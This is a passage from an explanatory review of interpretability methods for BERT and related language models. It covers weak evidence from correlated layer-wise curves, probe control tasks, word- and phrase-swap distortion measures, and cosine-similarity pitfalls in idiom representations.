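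### Why similar curves are weak evidence

Mohebbi and colleagues support both of their claims about oddity by pointing out that distance and probing accuracy follow similar curves. They also report accuracy by layer for several unrelated tasks, which provides a way to judge how strong this evidence is.

| Layer | Clause swaps | Word swaps | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% | 87% |
| 2 | 57% | 72% | 88% |
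| 3 | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 62% | 87% | 89% |
| 5 | 66% | 88% | 89% |
| 6 | 71% | 90% | 89% |
| 7 | 74% | 91% | 89% |
| 8 | 75% | 91% | 89% |
| 9 | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | 74% | 91% | 89% |
| 11 | 73% | 90% | 89% |
| 12 | 72% | 89% | 89% |

To get the Pearson correlation between clause swaps and word swaps, subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the two results at each layer, and add up the products. This gives 715. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares:

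r = 715 / √(629 × 1177) ≈ 0.83

The accuracy curves of two different tasks, one about the order of words and the other about the order of events, have a correlation of 0.83 even though they rise at different layers. By layer 3, the word-swap probe has made 27 of its 34 points of improvement, while the clause-swap probe has made only 5 of its 21.

The problem is clearer with verb tense, where the task is to tell whether the main verb of an unaltered sentence is in the past or the present. Accuracy on this task has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on clause swaps and 0.95 with accuracy on word swaps. These two correlations are rough because the tense accuracies are rounded and range only from 87% to 89%, but a curve that barely rises can evidently correlate strongly with one that rises a lot. Layer number alone has a correlation of 0.88 with clause-swap accuracy.

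The distance for "and" was not guaranteed to match clause-swap accuracy across layers. Accuracy at telling whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, for example, peaks in the middle of the network and then drops, and its correlation with clause-swap accuracy is only 0.45. If the distance for "and" had peaked at layer 3, it would have counted against the hypothesis. But almost any measure that grows with depth and then levels off would have passed the same test.

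Newer models have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on word swaps, clause swaps and randomly replaced words generally levels off in the same group of layers. So does accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or harmless.

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In 1926, Udny Yule compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recounts that the correlation was 0.95, because both were falling. The problem can also arise without a steady trend. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) studied pairs of series that wander up and down at random, independently of each other. However long the series are, their Pearson correlations have a standard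 deviation of about 0.49 around zero, a result from earlier work. Xie and Zhu showed that switching to Spearman's rank correlation only reduces it to 0.47. For long series, the usual significance tests also almost always falsely indicate a relationship.

Each layer of BERT starts from the output of the layer below, so neighboring points on its accuracy curves are far from independent, even though the curves are not random walks. The 12 layers therefore provide much less evidence than 12 separate measurements would, and a deeper model would not automatically solve this.

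A common remedy is to correlate the changes from one layer to the next instead of the values at each layer. The correlation between clause-swap and word-swap accuracy then drops from 0.83 to 0.35, which is not distinguishable from zero with 11 changes. Mohebbi and colleagues could apply the same calculation to their distances. They could also check whether the distance for "and" follows clause-swap accuracy more closely than word-swap accuracy, and whether the distance for the swapped words follows word-swap accuracy more closely. If each distance curve fits the other task's accuracy about as well as its own task's, the resemblance is not evidence about either task.

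Evidence that does not come from comparing layers would be even better. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, also began with two curves, one for how complex each layer's representations are and one for how well the layer predicts brain activity in people listening to stories. They tested a rival explanation, the layer's ability to predict the next word, in the same regression. They also followed complexity and brain prediction during training, and then trained models further to predict brain activity, which raised the complexity measure as well. For distances, one could similarly compare BERT at different stages of its training and see whether the representation of "and" begins to move when the probe begins to succeed.

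### What counts as a control

Mohebbi and colleagues also defend their results by arguing that most of their measurements, including the distances, use no trained classifier and so serve as controls themselves. This answers one specific worry about probes, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) made measurable in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so "glass" might be labeled an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only if it recognizes each word and has memorized its label. Using ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2%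 and 71.2%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but selectivity, the gap between real and random accuracy, is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The shape of an accuracy curve therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can memorize from each layer. A distance curve may resemble the accuracy curve without resembling the selectivity curve.

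Mohebbi and colleagues are right that a distance avoids this problem. It is also reassuring that the distances and the attribution scores point to the same word, since the distances don't depend on the probe. But doing without a classifier doesn't replace an experimental control, which removes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Hewitt and Liang removed the linguistic content of the labels. The equivalent for a distance is to swap the clauses without creating the oddity, as in the sentences about Ann and Bob.

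The attribution scores do depend on a classifier, so Mohebbi and colleagues checked them with new probes trained on a tenth of the data. They took their reasoning from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020): a strong regularity in the representations should be visible even with few examples. The average Pearson correlation between the old and new scores was 0.84 for word swaps but only 0.63 for clause swaps. The best layer for clause swaps reached 0.90, so others must have been well below the average. Clause swaps had the lowest average Spearman rank correlation of the five tasks, at 0.54.

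The authors' conclusion that this rules out a major role for the classifier is too strong, particularly for clause swaps. Both sets of probes were trained on the real labels, so if inverted sentences contain a simple clue, both will detect it.

A proper control task for whole sentences is harder to design. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the sentences in both training and testing, and their probes scored no better than chance. Even a probe with an enormous capacity to memorize would score at chance on this test, because when labels are shuffled sentence by sentence, nothing learned in training can help with a new sentence. The scores therefore don't support their interpretation that the probes were not simply memorizing. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning the random labels to words, which recur in new sentences.

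*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that their control task gives a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, only one label. The task therefore looks little like natural language and is best solved by pure memorization.

A more recent design stays closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that early states tend to succeed, but nothing more. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control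 in all 50 cases in the main analysis.

The same approach would suit clause swaps. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues quote an inverted sentence that opens with "Then" and has "at first" in its second clause, so its first word is a strong hint that the clauses were swapped. A researcher could group the sentences by their first word, shuffle the labels within each group, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. Any accuracy the real probe has beyond the control probe's would then have to come from something other than the first word. The researcher could do the same for the joining word and its position.

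## Swaps inside and across phrases

Two swaps can move words the same number of places but disrupt a sentence's structure by very different amounts. Comparing such swaps rules out displacement as an explanation for a difference in distance. The experiment with BERT's swapped words could not rule it out, because its baseline words did not move. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* and found that swaps across a phrase boundary change BERT's representations more than swaps inside a phrase. The difference is small and appears only in trained models. It is better evidence that BERT represents phrases than that it represents oddity, because both kinds of swap usually leave a broken sentence.

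### Three ways to rearrange a sentence

The sentences come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators marked each sentence's structure as a tree. The words are the leaves, and each branching point joins words into a phrase. For example, in "The market's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit", "the gloomy outlook" is a noun phrase inside a larger noun phrase that also contains "in Detroit".

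The first perturbation does not depend on this structure. Alleman and colleagues cut a sentence from left to right into blocks of n words, with n from 1 to 7, and shuffled the blocks. With blocks of three, the sentence about Detroit can become "The market's gloomy outlook in pessimism reflects the Detroit" (the Treebank counts "'s" as a word).

For the second perturbation, they swapped two phrases that contained no smaller phrases. As a control, they swapped two stretches of words that had the same lengths as the phrases but crossed phrase boundaries.

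The third perturbation, a swap of two neighboring words, is the closest to the BERT experiment. The two words can belong to the same phrase or to different ones. Their tree distance is the number of steps between them along the branches of the tree. Two words in the same phrase have a distance of 2, one step up to the phrase and one step down. Each phrase boundary between them adds a step.

| Neighboring words | Tree distance | Boundaries between them | After the swap |
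|---|---|---|---|
| the gloomy | 2 | 0 | reflects gloomy the outlook |
| in Detroit | 3 | 1 | the gloomy outlook Detroit in |
| pessimism reflects | 4 | 2 | The market's reflects pessimism the gloomy outlook |

### The distortion measure

Alleman and colleagues reduced each pair of sentences to one number per layer, which they called distortion. At a given layer, a sentence of T words is represented by a table with T rows and d columns, where d is 768 for the smaller BERT. If a word has several tokens, its row is the average of the tokens' vectors.

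They first standardized each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over the whole Treebank. This gives every dimension the same weight, so a few dimensions with unusually large values cannot dominate the result. They then put the rows of the altered sentence back in their original order, so that each word is compared with itself. Finally, they subtracted one table from the other, squared every entry, added up the squares, took the square root (this is the Frobenius norm) and divided by √(Td):

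distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z is the standardized table for the original sentence, Z̃ is the table for the altered one, and P⁻¹ undoes the reordering.

In an invented example with two words and two dimensions, "at" has the vector (1, 0) and "the" has (0, 1). After the swap, "the" comes first with (0, 0.5), followed by "at" with (1, 1). Comparing each word with itself gives differences of (0, −1) for "at" and (0, 0.5) for "the". The squares add up to 1.25, so the distortion is √(1.25/4), or about 0.56. Comparing the rows in the order they appear would give 0.75, because that includes the ordinary difference between "at" and "the".

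A distortion of √2, or about 1.41, means that the altered sentence's vectors resemble the originals no more than randomly drawn ones would. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so the difference between two independent draws from it has a variance of 2. The table has Td entries, so the expected sum of squares is 2Td, and the square root of that divided by √(Td) is √2. Distortion can exceed this value, since vectors that pointed in exactly the opposite direction would give 2.

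A raw cosine distance lacks this reference point. If the standardized tables have their typical length of √(Td), the cosine distance between them is half the square of the distortion, so a distortion of 1.41 corresponds to a cosine distance of 1, and 0.5 to 0.125. Subtracting the mean also reduces the effect of anisotropy.

The drawback is that one number covers the whole sentence, so a low value can mean that every word moved a little or that two words moved a lot. If a swap replaced two vectors in a 20-word sentence with random ones and left the other 18 unchanged, the distortion would be only 0.45. In a 40-word sentence, replacing two vectors this way would give 0.32.

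### Small blocks and large blocks

Shuffling single words distorted BERT's representations from the early layers onward. Shuffling larger blocks of words left the representations close to the originals until deeper layers. Alleman and colleagues concluded that deeper layers draw on longer stretches of text. The number of words that moved is unlikely to explain the difference, because it is about the same for every block size.

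However, block size affects how many neighboring words stay together. In a 20-word sentence, shuffling single words can separate all 19 pairs of neighbors, while shuffling blocks of five can separate only the three pairs where blocks meet. With large blocks, few words get new neighbors, and the change may take several layers of attention to reach the rest of the sentence. Distortion in later layers could therefore reflect this smaller disturbance as well as a longer context.

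The experiment also has no harmless change to compare with the shuffles. Wu and Khosla (2026) included one in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared which sentences are represented as similar in 16 models, from GPT-2 and BERT-style models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They calculated the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model, then took the rank correlation between the distances from two models. The average correlation was 0.47 for intact sentences. When one model received paraphrases instead, the correlation was 0.44, but with scrambled sentences it fell to 0.22.

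In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences gave nearly the same agreement as intact ones, and more than paraphrases did. With depth, agreement for paraphrases moved closer to that for intact sentences, while agreement for scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network. So the effect of scrambling builds up across layers in many models, and a change of wording does not have the same effect. The first-layer result is partly due to the method, because Wu and Khosla averaged each sentence's token vectors, and reordering the words leaves that average unchanged before the first layer. Their measure also compares different models, so it cannot be converted into a paired distance.

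### Whole phrases and neighboring words

Swapping two phrases distorted BERT's representations less than swapping two stretches of equal length that were not phrases, even for the words that stayed in place. In the clause-swap experiment by Mohebbi and colleagues, the distance for the unmoved words stayed low, but a low average can still differ between two kinds of swap. The distance for unmoved words may therefore give some information about how much a swap disrupts the sentence.

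Exchanging verb phrases caused more distortion than exchanging noun phrases. Verb phrases tend to be longer, so Alleman and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of length. A strong difference remained in the middle layers.

Swapping neighboring words gave the clearest result. Distortion was greater when the two words belonged to different phrases, and it increased with tree distance. The table shows, for some of BERT's layers, how much more distortion a swap across a phrase boundary caused than a swap inside a phrase.

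| Layer | Extra distortion across a boundary | Extra distortion with co-occurrence held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

The near-zero difference at the input is a useful check. The representations there contain only the words and their positions, so a fair comparison should show about the same effect for both kinds of swap.

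By layer 12, the extra distortion is only about 3% of the 1.41 expected from random vectors. This percentage understates the effect on the swapped words themselves. If only those two words moved in a 20-word sentence, raising their distortion from 1.0 to 1.1 would raise the sentence's distortion by 0.03. The phrase boundary therefore appears to matter, but it accounts for a modest share of the movement.

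The gap could also grow because distortions get larger overall. If every distortion doubled between two layers, the gap between the two kinds of swap would double too. Rank correlation avoids this problem because doubling every value leaves the ranks unchanged. The rank correlation between distortion and tree distance also increased across the layers.

### Words that often occur together

Words in the same phrase often occur together elsewhere too, so the effect might come from familiar word pairs and have nothing to do with grammar. Alleman and colleagues measured familiarity with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

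PMI(w, v) = log [ p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v)) ]

Suppose one word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of a text and another 1 in 10,000. By chance, they would form 1 in 10 million pairs. If they instead form 1 in 20,000, the pair is 500 times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2.

The researchers split the swaps at the median PMI and found the phrase effect in both halves. They then fitted a smooth curve to distortion as a function of PMI and tested whether the phrase boundary explained any of the remaining variation. The last column of the table above shows the results. From layer 2 onward, controlling for PMI removes roughly a fifth to a third of the effect, and the remainder is far too consistent to be chance. The differences at the input and layer 1 are not statistically significant.

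The control covers only one of the word pairs that a swap affects. When "waited at the station" becomes "waited the at station", the control uses the PMI of "at" and "the", the two words that changed places. But the swap also separates "waited" from "at" and "the" from "station", and creates "waited the" and "at station". These new pairs might be rarer when a swap crosses a phrase boundary than when it happens inside a phrase. A stricter control would include the frequency of all three new pairs: "waited the", "the at" and "at station".

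### Untrained models and other measures

Alleman and colleagues repeated the neighboring-word swaps in RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and XLNet, four other transformers from the same period, with similar results. When they ran each model with the random weights it had before training, distortion was the same at every layer and for every kind of swap.

The architecture alone therefore does not produce the pattern. The researchers attribute it to structural knowledge acquired in training, but the control does not support so specific a conclusion. Training also teaches a model which words are common, which ones occur together and what they mean, all of which an untrained model lacks.

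A model trained on sentences with shuffled words would be a more informative control, because it could learn which words occur in the same sentence but not their order. Alleman and colleagues suggested measuring distortion in the models that Sinha and colleagues had trained this way. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies a related test to one of them, a RoBERTa trained on fully shuffled sentences. Probes that recover grammatical links between words did considerably worse on this model for every type of link. Fixed expressions such as "up to", which were among the easiest links to recover from a normal model, were among the hardest to recover from this one. The phrase effect might well shrink in this model too, but the probe results cannot establish what the distances would be.

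Cosine similarity gave much the same results as the Frobenius norm. To calculate it, the researchers joined all the word vectors of a sentence into one long vector and subtracted its mean. They also tried canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of dimensions that match best across many original and altered sentences. They report these alternatives for shuffled blocks and phrase swaps, but only the Frobenius norm for swaps of neighboring words, the case closest to the BERT experiment.

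### What equal displacement leaves open

Swapping two neighboring words moves each by one place and gives each the same number of new neighbors, whether or not a phrase boundary separates them. Yet swaps within a phrase and swaps across a boundary distort BERT's representations by different amounts, so the distortion must also depend on something about which words are swapped.

A larger distance after a swap across phrases doesn't necessarily mean that BERT represents oddity. "Reflects gloomy the outlook", with a swap inside a phrase, is clearly wrong, and so is "The market's reflects pessimism", where the swap crosses two boundaries. The experiment therefore compares two broken sentences, the second perhaps worse than the first. BERT may represent how bad the result is, or it may just represent which words belong together, which changes more when a word leaves its phrase.

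Adverbs could help separate the two explanations. In the Treebank, an adverb such as "quickly" normally forms a phrase of its own, so changing "She quickly left" to "She left quickly" crosses a boundary without causing an error. Oddity is the better explanation if such swaps distort the representations less than "gloomy the outlook" does, and phrase boundaries are the better explanation if they distort them more.

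Greek allows more harmless reorderings because its case endings mark who did what to whom. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, built pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject comes before or after the verb in a relative clause. Both orders are grammatical and mean the same thing. They used Llama-Krikri-8B, a Llama model adapted to Greek, and gave a probe four summary statistics of the vectors that follow the start of the clause. The probe distinguished the two orders from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers and fell toward chance in the last layers.

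A model can thus represent a change of order that introduces no error, and a probe can be most accurate in the middle layers without detecting an error. However, the subject-first order is also the standard one, so the probe may be detecting how usual the order is. The study does not report paired distances.

Wu and Khosla's experiment contains the opposite case, a swap that keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. Turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president" barely affected the agreement between models. Changes of logical meaning, such as turning "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" into "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Both altered sentences are grammatical, so the size of a change in the representations need not match the size of an error, and one change of meaning can have a far larger effect than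 another.

### What the probes lose

Distortion, as Alleman and colleagues acknowledge, "may or may not reflect" a change in specific linguistic information. They tested this with probes trained on intact sentences and then applied to altered ones. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted the type of phrase two levels above the word in the tree, which the researchers called its grandparent tag. The last predicted the tree distance between every pair of words, using a matrix B with 100 rows:

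tree distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(wᵢ − wⱼ)‖²

For each probe, they compared the probability of the correct answer before and after the swap:

impairment = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x̃)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the impairment is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers averaged the impairment over 600 sentences for each layer and each kind of swap, then compared these averages with distortion.

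Distortion was only weakly related to the loss of part-of-speech information. This makes sense, because "gloomy" is still an adjective when it is in the wrong place. For the grandparent tags, the relationship was consistently positive only when the swap crossed a phrase boundary. For the parse tree, it was positive for every kind of swap, and impairment rose more steeply with distortion when the swapped words were farther apart in the tree.

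These relationships are measured across layers, so depth could produce any one of them, as it could the similar curves in the clause-swap experiment. But depth is the same for all three probes and their results differ, which is reasonable evidence that the movement affects information about the parse tree more than information about parts of speech.

A single distance cannot show this, because it ignores direction. Here too, calculating the share of each difference vector's squared length that lies in the directions the probe uses would help. The parse-tree probe uses at most 100 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so a difference vector with a random direction would have a share of about 13%. A much larger share would show that a swap changes the parse-tree information in particular, not just the representation in general.

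Impairment can also be misleading, because the probe is scored against labels from the original sentence. If a model correctly represented the new structure of "She left quickly", its representations would no longer match the old tree, and the probe's score would fall. Changes unrelated to syntax can also lower the score. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) reports that probes did noticeably worse, in some cases about as badly as random guessing, even when words were replaced with others chosen to keep the sentence's structure as intact as possible.

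Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested parse-tree probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the larger BERT, and found that the probes tend to link words that stand close together. In simple sentences, putting a few adverbs between a subject and its verb lowered the accuracy for that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A swap changes which words stand close together, so this bias could cause some of the impairment. How predictable a word was had little effect on the probes, which makes it less likely that the impairment comes merely from unexpected words, although the study did not test swapped words.

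### How much attention explains

Alleman and colleagues also asked whether changes in attention account for the effect of tree distance. For each word, they compared the attention weights a in the original sentence with the weights ã in the altered one, using relative entropy:

Δa = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / ãⱼ)

This measure of the change in attention is zero if the weights stay the same. If a word divides its attention equally between two words and then gives 90% to one and 10% to the other, the measure is about 0.51. The researchers averaged it over all the words in a sentence.

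For swaps across a phrase boundary, attention hardly changed in the early layers and changed more in the later ones. The change was usually larger when the swapped words were further apart in the tree. When the researchers controlled for the change in attention, the correlation between distortion and tree distance fell substantially but did not disappear. They concluded that attention explains part of the effect and that distortion from earlier layers also contributes.

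Attention is the only way for one word to affect another, so it may seem strange that it explains only part of the effect. But relative entropy covers only the weights, and a swap can also change the values that they multiply. For small changes:

change in output ≈ (change in weights) × values + weights × (change in values)

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use this division to study how disturbances spread through a transformer. Even with fixed weights, a change in one word's vector spreads to every word that attends to it.

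The statistical control cannot show how much each part contributes, because a layer computes its attention weights from the previous layer's representations. If those representations have already changed, the weights change too, so controlling for the weights also removes some of the effect of the earlier change. A direct test would run the model on the altered sentence with the original sentence's attention weights, matched word by word, and measure how much distortion remained.

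### Distances that grow with depth

Both the swapped words in BERT and the gap between the two kinds of swap suggest that differences build up from layer to layer. But distances also grow after changes meant to be as harmless as possible. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced one token at a time with the token whose input embedding was most similar. For each of 500 reviews, they picked the five replacements that changed the input least and tracked the Euclidean distance through the layers. The distance grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell.

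Most of these replacements involved punctuation marks and numbers, so they were unlikely to change a review's meaning much. Some introduced errors, because a word with a similar embedding doesn't always fit the sentence. For example, the closest token to "ashamed" is "embarrassed", which would turn "ashamed of himself" in one review into "embarrassed of himself". Even so, it is hard to attribute the general growth to odd wording.

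Conti and colleagues also found that substitutes for rare words are more distant than substitutes for common ones, so replacing a rare word causes a larger shift at the input. Experiments that replace ordinary words with odd ones therefore need to match the two for frequency.

Ordinary replacements can also move the representations of the surrounding words a long way. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) compared "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!" at layer 8 of BERT.

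| Word | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| enjoying | 4.2 |
| a | 6.6 |
| beautiful | 7.1 |
| day / walk | 17.8 |
| at | 8.9 |
| the | 8.0 |
| park / beach | 15.8 |

In other sentences from the same study, most words' vectors at this layer have a length of about 20. If that holds here, the distances for "at" and "the" correspond to cosine distances of about 0.10 and 0.08. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the movement as BERT re-encoding these words to keep the sentence's meaning consistent. Without a baseline, it shows only that the words' context changed. This is a single pair of sentences, but it shows that an unchanged word's vector can move noticeably even when both sentences are normal.

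Jaca and colleagues tested changes that don't correspond to words by adding tiny random vectors to a token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on Qwen and in a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, leveled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. BERT's accuracy at detecting swapped words follows roughly the same pattern, rising steeply, leveling off and then dropping slightly. The models differ, and one curve measures distance while the other measures accuracy, but a random vector contains no linguistic error that a model could detect.

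Conti and colleagues attribute the drop at the last layer in the film-review experiment to the extra training on classification. That may be part of the reason, but Jaca and colleagues also saw the disturbance shrink in models that generate text. They suggest that the last layers narrow the possibilities to a definite next token.

How much the distance grows with depth also depends on how it is scaled. Conti and colleagues measured raw Euclidean distance, but vectors can differ in length from layer to layer, so the same distance may be a larger change at one layer than at another. Dividing by the typical distance between unrelated words at each layer would correct for this. Standardizing the dimensions, as Alleman and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

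Random changes to the embeddings could serve as a baseline for swaps. A researcher could add a random vector to the embedding of "at" in the original sentence, then measure the distance that this change and the swap each produce at every layer. The vector should be as long as the difference between the word's two position embeddings. If the swap produced the larger distance, the excess would have to come from something more specific than the network's tendency to amplify any change. Because a swap alters two tokens, the fairest baseline would add a random vector to both.

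## Idiomatic compounds and the trouble with high cosine similarity

A change can ruin the meaning of a phrase while its representation stays close to the original, just as a harmless change can move a representation a long way. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), He, Garcia and colleagues replaced expressions such as "eager beaver" with true synonyms, misleading synonyms and random words. In BERT, a sentence containing random words was almost as similar to the original as a sentence containing a true synonym. One reason cosine similarity can mislead is that a single dimension may dominate it, which also makes it hard to compare paired distances between layers.

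### Four kinds of replacement

Noun compounds are short expressions that range from compositional to idiomatic. "Research project" is compositional because its meaning follows from its parts, while "eager beaver" is idiomatic because it means a very keen worker. The dataset contains 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, which people rated from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional). Its 32,200 sentences include natural ones and neutral ones, such as "This is an eager beaver", whose context doesn't reveal the compound's meaning. Each compound appears in both types.

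He and colleagues replaced each compound in four ways. For "eager beaver", they used a true synonym ("hardworking person"), synonyms of its individual words ("impatient rodent"), and one of its own words (such as "beaver"). They also used random words of similar frequency, such as "supermarket city" for "police car".

They compared the representations before and after each replacement in nine models, ranging from Word2Vec and GloVe, which give every word one fixed vector, to the larger BERT and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. For the transformers, they used the last four layers and averaged the vectors of the relevant tokens. The table gives the average cosine similarities for natural English sentences.

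| Replacement | BERT, whole sentence | BERT, compound only | LLaMA2, compound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True synonym | 0.988 | 0.816 | 0.702 |
| One of the compound's words | 0.992 | 0.849 | 0.828 |
| Synonyms of the parts | 0.983 | 0.780 | 0.668 |
| Random words | 0.979 | 0.746 | 0.631 |

Replacing a compound with a synonym gives a similarity of 0.988, but replacing it with random words still gives 0.979. Nearly all of the similarity therefore has nothing to do with the synonym, and the high score alone doesn't show that BERT recognizes the synonym as a paraphrase. The natural English sentences average 23.4 words, and more than 91% of the words are the same in both versions, so averaging over the sentence hides most of the change.

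Comparing only the compound with its replacement removes this overlap, and the similarities drop. But a single word from the compound is still more similar to it than a true synonym, even though "beaver" is a poor substitute for "eager beaver". In the neutral sentences, BERT's average similarity is 0.854 for true synonyms and 0.855 for random words.

The results for "grey matter" are the most striking. In BERT, its average cosine similarity is 0.68 to "brain", 0.91 to "silvery material" and 0.92 to random words. As distances, these are 0.32, 0.09 and 0.08, so "brain", which keeps the meaning, is four times as far from the original as the random words.

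Unlike the paired distances in the swap experiments, these distances are between different words in the same position. Two different words have different embeddings before the model processes any context, so some of the distance comes from the embeddings themselves.

### Affinity and Scaled Similarity

He and colleagues proposed two measures that compare each similarity with an alternative. The first, Affinity, is the difference between two similarities. For a target T and two replacements A and B:

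Affinity(A, B | T) = sim(A, T) − sim(B, T)

In LLaMA2, "eager beaver" has an average similarity of 0.66 to its true synonym and 0.53 to the synonyms of its parts. The Affinity is the difference, 0.66 − 0.53 = 0.13, so the true synonym is closer. For "grey matter" in BERT, the Affinity is 0.68 − 0.91 = −0.23, so "silvery material" is closer than "brain".

Affinity has a drawback in a model where everything is similar. If even unrelated words have a similarity of 0.95, no replacement can beat them by more than 0.05. Scaled Similarity corrects for this by treating the similarity to random words as zero:

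Scaled Similarity(A | T) = [sim(A, T) − sim(random, T)] / [1 − sim(random, T)]

In LLaMA2, random words have a similarity of 0.60 to "eager beaver". The Scaled Similarity of the true synonym is therefore (0.66 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15. A perfect paraphrase would score 1 and a replacement no better than random words would score 0, so a raw similarity of 0.66 is a poor result.

The formula becomes simpler with cosine distances, because Scaled Similarity equals one minus the ratio of two of them:

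Scaled Similarity = 1 − (distance to the replacement) / (distance to random words)

For "eager beaver", this is 1 − 0.34/0.40 = 0.15, so the true synonym is 85% as far away as random words. A researcher can divide a paired distance by a random distance in the same way.

Averaged over the compounds in natural English sentences, the Scaled Similarity of true synonyms was only 0.08 in BERT and 0.19 in LLaMA2. Word2Vec, which doesn't use context, scored 0.16. The BERT average is unreliable because the scores have a standard deviation of 0.74. When random words are already very similar to the target, the denominator is close to zero, which magnifies small differences. A synonym whose similarity to the target is 0.05 lower than that of the random words scores −0.125 if the random words' similarity is 0.60, but −1 if it is 0.95.

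### Comparison with human ratings

A true synonym should be similar to its compound whether or not the compound is idiomatic, so its similarity should not correlate with human ratings of compositionality. Synonyms of the parts should be closer in meaning to the compound when it is compositional, so their similarity should rise with the rating. The table compares these expectations with the Spearman correlations for natural English sentences.

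| Measure | Expected correlation | BERT | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the true synonym | None | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Similarity of the parts' synonyms | Positive | −0.40 | 0.29 |
| Similarity of random words | None | −0.58 | Not significant |
| Affinity, true synonym over parts' synonyms | Negative | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Affinity, true synonym over random words | None | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Scaled Similarity of the true synonym | None | 0.63 | 0.38 |

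Most of the correlations contradict the expectations. The more idiomatic a compound is, the less its representation resembles that of its true synonym. He and colleagues conclude that the models mostly combine the meanings of the individual words and do not yet represent idioms accurately.

In BERT, random words are more similar to idiomatic compounds than to compositional ones, which gives the correlation of −0.58. Affinity and Scaled Similarity both use this similarity as a baseline, so their correlations with the ratings may also come partly from the random words rather than the synonyms.

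Some true synonyms also share a word with the compound, such as "alcoholic courage" for "Dutch courage". When He and colleagues removed these cases, the correlation for Scaled Similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.57 in BERT and from 0.38 to 0.15 in LLaMA2. Shared words therefore explain much of the pattern in LLaMA2 but little of it in BERT.

The number of words may also affect the similarity. "Brain" is one word, while "grey matter", "silvery material" and the random replacements are two. Suppose every word's vector is the sum of a part common to all words and an unrelated part of its own, both of length 1. Two unrelated words then have a cosine of 0.5. Averaging two words' vectors leaves the common part intact but halves the squared length of the rest. Two unrelated two-word phrases then have a cosine of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, while a single word and an unrelated phrase have a cosine of 1/√(2 × 1.5) ≈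 0.58. This puts one-word synonyms at a disadvantage, and idiomatic compounds may have more of them than other compounds do. Comparing "brain" with single random words would be fairer.

The findings also concern averaged vectors and cosine similarity. A model can still explain an idiom correctly, and a probe might find the idiom's meaning in directions that have little effect on the cosine.

### A few dimensions can dominate cosine

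Ethayarajh measured anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into similar directions, as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens at a layer:

anisotropy = average of cos(x, y) over random pairs of tokens x and y

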